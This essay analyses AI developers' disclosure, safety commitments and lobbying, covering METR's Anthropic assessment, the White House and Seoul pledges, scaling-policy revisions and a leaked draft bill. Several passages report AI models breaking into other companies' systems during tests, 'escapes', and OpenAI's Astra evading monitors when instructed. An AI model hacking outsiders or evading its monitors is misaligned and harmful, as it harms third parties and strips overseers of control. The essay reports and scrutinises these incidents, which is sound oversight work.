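Anthropic's main dispute over disclosure concerned how fast its own research was speeding up. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI systems, studied the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. It did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models.

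METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But the terms of access let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). McCandlish also acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

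Redaction on this scale was unusual for METR. Earlier in 2026 it had examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control, and it reported that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). But that report covered a different subject, and details of how a company speeds up its research are worth far more to rivals than most evidence about misbehaving agents.

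Anthropic's reason for the redactions fits its stated concern about the pace of AI, because a company that fears a race should not want to help others speed up. It also fits commercial self-interest, so the redactions are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives. They also don't clearly break a rule Anthropic had urged on others. It had endorsed SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from their published safety documents if they describe what they removed and why.

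Anthropic's own public reporting is harder to defend. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a private version. He reports that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning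 threshold.

Reactions to the November assessment were mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing an investigation with what METR called "unprecedented" access, and was willing to accept the redactions if publication required them. He also backed a proposal by Piper, who had exposed OpenAI's agreements, that Congress subpoena Anthropic. News coverage such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the company's speed alongside the industry's talk of slowing down. Anthropic may have attracted more criticism than rivals that let nobody study their acceleration in such depth. If so, other developers have a reason to disclose nothing.

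On 27 November, the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science asked for METR's full report, without the redactions. Anthropic had already declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). On 4 December, White refused the committee's request on the company's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, called it a trade-off, and pointed to Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. A government could hardly enforce such a limit without the kind of evidence Anthropic was withholding.

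The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that leading AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. This is direct evidence that the redactions reduced the company's credibility somewhat with a legislator, although Byrne may already have had those concerns. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's stated reason applies much less to that request, since a confidential copy would help rivals only if it leaked.

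## How far have developers kept their safety commitments?

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether developers keep their promises. In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they complied. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what they could from the companies' own publications.

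### The White House commitments

The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking their wording from the commitments. The promise to protect unreleased model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

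The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The study's results section gives this average as 22.9%, which cannot be right because only five companies scored anything and none met more than two of the three indicators. Together they earned at most 10 of 48 points, or 20.8%.

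A company scored zero when the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had kept a commitment, so a zero could mean that it broke its promise or that it kept it without saying so. For example, only Anthropic earned the point for detecting insider threats, because no other company had mentioned such a programme. Google and Microsoft may well have one but keep the details from potential spies.

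Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so failing to disclose information there comes close to a breach. OpenAI scored zero on two of the seven reporting indicators, which covered its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Those zeros are better evidence of a broken promise than Meta's zero on security, although a company could dispute what counts as an adequate report.

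Scores can also be too generous. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct undermined the commitment. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Readers also cannot tell from the scores whether a company would have done the same things without the promise.

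Vague wording caused some of these problems. For example, it is unclear exactly what a company must do to "empower" its safety teams. The first version of the commitments also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company with weaker models had arguably promised nothing about them.

### The Seoul commitments and late reports

The promises companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check because one had a deadline. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a risk intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those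 thresholds.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks in time, but the French developer Mistral did not. xAI published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and said it would finish the document within three months. It missed that deadline too and published the final version in August 2025. Outsiders can establish a breach here without inside information, because the promise was to publish something by a certain day.

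Signatories set their own thresholds, so they could meet the deadline without accepting much restraint. A company could even define an intolerable risk as one much greater than the risks its rivals were already creating.

Developers have also published safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it its most intelligent model, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Google explained that the release was experimental, but this is a weak excuse because the public was already using the model and faced whatever risks it carried. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of breaching the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The lapse lasted only weeks, however, and when Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published both a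 general report and a separate one on severe risks that month.

OpenAI and xAI did similar things. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report about six weeks later. OpenAI's reason is better than Google's if GPT-4.1 added no new dangers, but it let OpenAI decide which of its models the promise covered.

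### Expert ratings

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of independent experts grades companies using public evidence and any answers the companies give to a survey. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five, including Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. No company received higher than a D for its plans to control AI systems much more capable than people.

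These grades measure whether a company's precautions are adequate in the panel's opinion, regardless of what it promised. A company that promised little and did exactly that would get a poor grade without breaking any commitment. This is why OpenAI could score 83% in the White House study and only a C+ here. The survey adds some unpublished information, but companies also get credit for taking part. The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, which is a reason to check the evidence behind its grades.

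Neither method goes far into why a company fell short. For that, individual promises are more useful.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%.

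The pledge was smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 (an invented figure). The pledge would then have been 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company was using 500 units a year by 2026, the team's share that year would have been 1%. Since the pledged amount did not grow as the race became more expensive, a failure to provide it would be hard to blame on competition.

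In August 2024, after five senators had asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before. But OpenAI could keep this version while breaking the original, because the new wording changed who would get the computing power and "safety efforts" could include routine work such as filtering a chatbot's answers.

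Strictly, the four years do not end until July 2027. To check either version, outsiders would need figures on how OpenAI divides its computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also gives a figure of 20%, but that is the extra computing power OpenAI needs to monitor its models, as a share of the computing power it monitors.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

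Some developers write exceptions into their promises. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level could make existing dangers significantly worse, for instance by helping a novice create a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it.

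The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to require weaker safeguards if a rival releases a system at either level without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced this with the phrase "we may adjust our requirements", which became a focus of criticism, according to Fortune (2025). The full clause is stricter, because OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

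The last condition is weak when it matters most, because almost any safeguard is more protective than a rival's if the rival has none. Much therefore depends on OpenAI's own judgement of overall risk. The clause does not distinguish misuse from a model acting against its instructions, though the reasoning behind the overall-risk condition makes much less sense for the second. If anybody can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing, but a rival's unsafe model does not make an escape by OpenAI's any less harmful.

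The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI tracks under the framework. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said persuasion did not fit that definition. It kept separate rules against using its products for political campaigning. Like the clause about rivals, this was an open revision rather than a broken promise, but the framework no longer required OpenAI to hold back a model for being too good at manipulating people.

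### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and was the first of its kind. The original, as quoted by PC Gamer, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a version that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

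The main commitments Anthropic dropped were its promise to pause and a future commitment to protect model weights from theft by hostile governments. It turned the second into a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

Anthropic's old promise was also less firm than many people believed. GovAI points out that a footnote had always contained an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

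| Safety framework | Where the company starts | What rivals' conduct can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Strong safeguards before it trains or releases a more dangerous model | It may lower them if a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Existing safeguards, plus public goals that do not bind it | It will delay if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant rival has strong safeguards and it does not |
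| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe risk | It may lower them, but must stay more protective than the rival |

The change of starting point matters because companies know little about each other's safeguards. Under the old policy, the pause stayed in force if Anthropic could not tell what its rivals were doing. Now Anthropic can continue in that situation, because its promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about every relevant rival. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these promises apply.

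The company's main defence was competition. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. In a longer explanation, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that was not enough to prove them dangerous. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since RAND, an American research institute, had found the highest security level it defines "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have gone against the purpose of the policy.

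Anthropic deserves some credit for saying what it was giving up. A company that wanted only to look consistent could have kept the promise in name while removing its substance, and fewer people would have noticed. Jordan and colleagues' experiments suggest that such candour should make people who feel misled less angry.

Many people were angry anyway. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. GovAI blames Anthropic partly for letting people believe that the pause was binding. The two GovAI researchers were less worried about losing the pause itself, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to carry it out. The revision could reduce trust only slightly among readers this sceptical, but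 much more among those who had taken the company at its word.

Anthropic's old policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a reckless rival pulled ahead, so whether the competition defence justifies the revision depends on why that exception was not enough. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". GovAI's best answer is that a company facing a ruinous pause has a motive to deny that its model is dangerous, or to argue that its own contribution to the danger is small. Without the pause, it can report the danger honestly. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, in which it is supposed to disclose when a model poses a significant risk. Honest reporting would be a real gain, but Anthropic mostly judges its own risks, whereas outsiders can often see a pause.

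The revision is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within its thresholds. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic (2026), in the policy's version history). This adds no commitment, since any company is free to pause.

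The version history records smaller changes too. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting model weights so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, but made it eight days before first applying the standard to a model. In 2024 Anthropic also admitted to several breaches of the original policy, including finishing a round of tests three days late. Few companies would have reported so short a delay, but Anthropic responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, which made the rule easier to keep.

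### Promises kept at a cost

The same policy led Anthropic to take expensive steps. To meet its standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, the company built systems that scan users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones. It activated these and other protections in May 2025, although it was not certain that any model had crossed the threshold for requiring them. In October 2026 Amodei listed other steps that he said had cost the company commercially, including delaying the release of its powerful model Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

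In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI confirmed on 18 August that it had afterwards stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. The company said this work had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no figures. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at that point. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August.

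Even a company with little concern for safety, though, would have had reasons to stop after its models attacked another business. OpenAI needed to prevent a second attack, reassure customers and limit its legal exposure. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step", but that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

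On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. For a model at that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused many of its uses of Astra but continued some training and testing under new security rules. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI complied, because that depends on whether those rules were adequate and whether OpenAI had settled them before the work continued.

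OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it still said it would make that update later. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released the model two days later. The 2025 statement was weaker than a promise, and OpenAI did strengthen its safeguards by initially limiting Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try, which gave critics evidence they could not have obtained themselves.

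Most of these promises concern what happens before a model's public release, and several of the worst failures of 2026 happened inside the companies. OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's models were running without their usual monitoring when they broke into three companies (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Testing a model without safeguards can be legitimate because it shows what the model can do. But the company then needs some other way to contain the model, and outsiders can learn little about that containment from a safety report on the released version.

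OpenAI has sometimes restricted a model before anyone outside knew of a problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company withdrew a model built for long tasks from its own staff after seeing new kinds of failure, then restored limited access once it had added monitoring. In late September, after another escape, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months. Two days after that news, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a new public norm that would require developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still writing the framework for applying this norm to its own work.

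## What does private lobbying do to alliances with safety advocates?

Groups that campaign for AI safety laws often work with the companies those laws would bind. A developer can explain to legislators how testing works, and its support makes it harder for opponents to say that the whole industry objects to a bill. In turn, the groups vouch for the developer by campaigning with it. But they rarely attend its lobbyists' meetings with legislators, so they have to judge from its record what it would accept there.

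Misjudging an ally can weaken a safety group. Suppose, using invented scores, that a group and a developer both publicly ask for a strict bill rated 8 out of 10, and the group would oppose anything below 6. If the developer privately tells legislators it would support a 4, they can pass one and announce that a company known for safety backs it. The group loses much of its bargaining power, even though the developer never publicly disagreed with it.

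Private lobbying can be honest. Congressional staff ask companies for draft wording, and a company may offer modest text because it thinks stronger text would not pass. Advocates compromise for the same reason, but they have a fair complaint if the company's private text falls well below what its public statements led them to expect.

### Earlier disputes

In September 2022, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Eight months later, Altman made the company's best-known call for regulation, asking Congress to create a licensing agency. The public learned of the European paper only after his testimony. People who had welcomed the testimony then had reason to ask which rules OpenAI would support once they were drafted.

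In 2024, several developers took positions on California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and would have let the state sue them. Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from Congress. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, both former OpenAI employees, publicly complained that Altman called for regulation but opposed it when a real bill appeared. Anthropic asked for amendments that reduced the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After the bill's author accepted many of them, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some advocates disliked the amendments, but they knew what Anthropic wanted because its letters were public.

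In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to several non-profit groups that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home. In it, OpenAI demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California safety bill that Encode was campaigning for. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, was funding its critics, and Encode had filed a brief in that case. That would explain questions about money much better than a demand for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly expressed unease about the subpoenas. An advocate who has received such a demand has an obvious reason not to confide in the company again.

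People linked to AI developers have also financed opposing sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political committee launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, favours light national rules over state ones. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, so his donation is better evidence of his views than of OpenAI's policy. The committee campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law. Meta funded political committees of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That donation committed the company itself and probably reassured safety advocates, but allies can't infer from it what Anthropic's lobbyists will put in a bill.

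### The draft that leaked

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly argued for government power to stop dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

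To block a model, the government would have to go through several steps:

1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, assesses the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator, provided the payment does not depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a listed kind, it has 72 hours from the end of its assessment to tell Commerce.
3. Commerce petitions the federal district court in Washington and makes its own case that the model is dangerous.
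4. A judge decides whether to suspend the model.

Hashim reports that the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

The draft would also require developers to adopt safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 15 days, according to *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu. In exchange, the bill would displace state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

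陈 suspected regulatory capture, arguing that the leading companies could adapt to these rules at little cost while newcomers would have to pay heavily to enter the market. Anthropic's June framework makes this less likely. It covered only developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent at least $1 billion a year on AI research. 陈 counted five such companies. A start-up would therefore be exempt until it was already large. The limits on the government's power to block models more plausibly favour the leading companies, since the government is most likely to want to block theirs.

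### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill on the same subject, the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House on 23 July with five original co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements, varying with a developer's size, for safety documents, independent audits and incident reports. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan took these provisions from their Great American AI Act, a broader draft they published in June.

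| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may audit | Evaluators that register and certify themselves | Evaluators that meet licensing requirements and standards |
| State laws on frontier AI | Displaces those of California, New York and Illinois | Displaces much the same laws |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Removes it from legislatures and courts | No equivalent bar |
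| Company security, escaped models and automated AI research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |

This comparison follows Hashim. The draft's provisions on automated research are a real advantage because developers now do much of that research with AI.

Licensing auditors matters because the companies they inspect usually pay them. In July, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, had argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that auditors without firm standards would compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The June draft would have let a federal agency license auditors, revoke their licences, and write rules on conflicts of interest and on what an audit must cover. Anthropic's draft never allowed Commerce to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules as AI changed.

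The FRONTIER Act also fell short of what safety advocates wanted. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework so far but opposed passing it as written, because for three years it would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He also noted that it left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that at least one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Critics of Anthropic were therefore comparing its draft with a compromise that some of them already considered too weak.

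A more direct proposal in Congress, a bipartisan bill sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### Reactions from safety advocates

Calvin said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the judge would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but would not be told to weigh the harm of leaving it available. He also thought the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model than it is under existing law. Bullock repeated his warning that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits". He had made the same argument about an Illinois law whose audit provisions he otherwise praised, so his objection did not depend on distrust of Anthropic.

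Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, thought a bill that displaced state safety laws should at least create federal rules that could evolve. Hashim, writing in the AI publication *Transformer*, concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. He also cited Bores among the critics of its lobbying, even though a committee linked to Public First Action, the group Anthropic had funded, had supported Bores's campaign for Congress.

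Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the criticisms one by one. On preemption, he wrote that Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard", and that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He admitted that the draft's wording was "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

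Preemption is the best-supported part of the charge of inconsistency. Anthropic's own representative conceded that the private text did not match the public position well, so critics did not have to guess what the company had meant by a narrow override. He attributed the mismatch to bad drafting, which allies cannot easily verify. Even if he is right, a company that wants its allies' trust has a strong reason to check the clause they care about most before it sends the bill to Congress.

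Cimino defended the limits on blocking as a balance between speed and protection against abuse. He compared the proposed court order to existing emergency powers over workplace dangers and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that American workplace law lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer first. He thought frontier AI called for the same approach, with the government stopping the model first and arguing afterwards, because some mistakes could not be undone. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

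Cimino said that Anthropic had copied its harm thresholds from California. The figures match, but California uses them to define which risks a developer must plan for and report. Anthropic's draft used them to decide when the government could intervene, and also required the danger to be imminent. A threshold reasonable for a planning duty can be much too high for an emergency power. 陈 noted that no publicly known AI safety incident would have met the draft's threshold. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds, and said the draft did not protect companies from liability.

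Anthropic also had legitimate reasons to fear an unrestricted power to block models. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the blacklisting in court. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Bullock criticised the Commerce Department's decision for its lack of due process. A developer could want the government to stop dangerous models and still want a judge to check the government's reasons. This could explain why Anthropic wanted a court hearing, but not why its draft left out the danger to the public from an unblocked model.

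Mowshowitz was more troubled by what the draft showed about Anthropic's bargaining position. A company that circulates a bill tells Congress what it is asking for, even if it would prefer something stronger. He concluded that Anthropic could accept a compromise he would reject. Cimino had said that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law, but to an ally this confirmed that the company had asked for less than it wanted.

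Outsiders could examine Anthropic's draft only because somebody leaked it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation on 2 June, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Advocates can read the blueprint, but they can't compare it with what Altman said in those meetings. The leak exposed Anthropic to scrutiny that its rivals did not face, so it does not show that Anthropic lobbies less consistently than they do.

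### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

After Cimino's statement, Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and gave nine examples of conduct that troubled him. Amodei replied publicly and at length. Mowshowitz reproduced and summarised the exchange on 27 October.

| Calvin's example | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business that predated his call for slower development |
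| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| The revised scaling policy | Needed for flexibility |
| A separate, weaker framework for legal compliance | Needed for flexibility |
| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration | Could have been handled better |
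| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better |
| The draft bill | Could have been handled better |

The chip team and the computing deals are weak evidence of inconsistency. Anthropic had never promised to stay small, and by Amodei's account both came before his September 2026 call to slow down, which is more forgivable than if they had come after it. But Anthropic will use the computing power after that call, so the timing of the deals only partly answers the complaint.

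Calvin had a stronger case about AI research. Amodei wants a legal limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, but Anthropic was using Claude to develop AI while he argued for it. The competition defence may apply here, but calling the work "ordinary business" is a weaker defence because it is the work he wants governments to restrain.

Anthropic openly dropped a promise to pause when it revised its scaling policy. Its separate compliance framework, which received less attention, contained no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally, according to Calvin. If so, the company put its stricter commitments in a document that regulators could not enforce and gave them a weaker one to enforce. Flexibility is useful when the science is changing, but a company can usually cite it to avoid any duty it doesn't want. The omission matters more because Anthropic's models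 had broken into other companies' systems before any release safeguard could apply.

Amodei conceded the most about the letter to Congress, the comment and the bill. The letter described incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this explanation. Of everything Calvin listed, the letter probably matters most for governance credibility, because legislators depend on companies to explain such incidents accurately. The comment about second place was only a remark, and Amodei contradicted it in his November essay, where he wrote that his strategy works better for a leading company but still works somewhat for one that is behind.

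Amodei argued that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety over the previous year far outweighed Calvin's list. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he gave nine main examples. They vary a lot in how much Anthropic gave up, and so in how strongly they signal its commitment to safety.

Anthropic was the first major technology company to endorse SB 53 (Perlo, 2025). Amodei said this was politically dangerous at the time, and a White House adviser soon accused the company of seeking regulatory capture. But Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" it already followed, so complying would require little of it. Amodei also said that Anthropic had wanted a stronger law and that other interests had prevented it. This is plausible, because CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become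 law.

Anthropic blocks some questions about biology, and Amodei said the company had seen worrying results in trials and possible attempts at misuse. The blocks inconvenience legitimate researchers, who can switch to another provider. A company that cared only about sales would probably block less, although it would still want to avoid blame for an attack.

Holding back a powerful model like Mythos costs a company revenue and gives rivals time to catch up. But before giving the developer full credit for waiting, outsiders would need to know whether it could have released Mythos sooner.

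The blacklisting and the court case make Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon one of the clearest sacrifices on the list. The company had refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This is good evidence that it will sometimes defend a principle against a powerful customer, but weaker evidence about whether it would accept strict regulation of itself.

Anthropic loses money by refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Controls on chip exports, however, also hold back its Chinese competitors, so a company with no interest in safety could support them. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic some credit for supporting the controls because OpenAI had stopped doing so.

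Anthropic's long reports on models and risks have repeatedly given critics material to use against it, and a company interested only in its image would probably publish less. SB 53 now requires some of this disclosure, so only what Anthropic publishes beyond the legal minimum is voluntary.

The June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* accompanied the framework that Anthropic later turned into its draft bill. Amodei was therefore claiming credit for the public version of the proposal while Calvin was criticising the private version. Publishing the essay may have annoyed opponents of regulation, but it is less valuable as a signal if the bill that follows is weaker.

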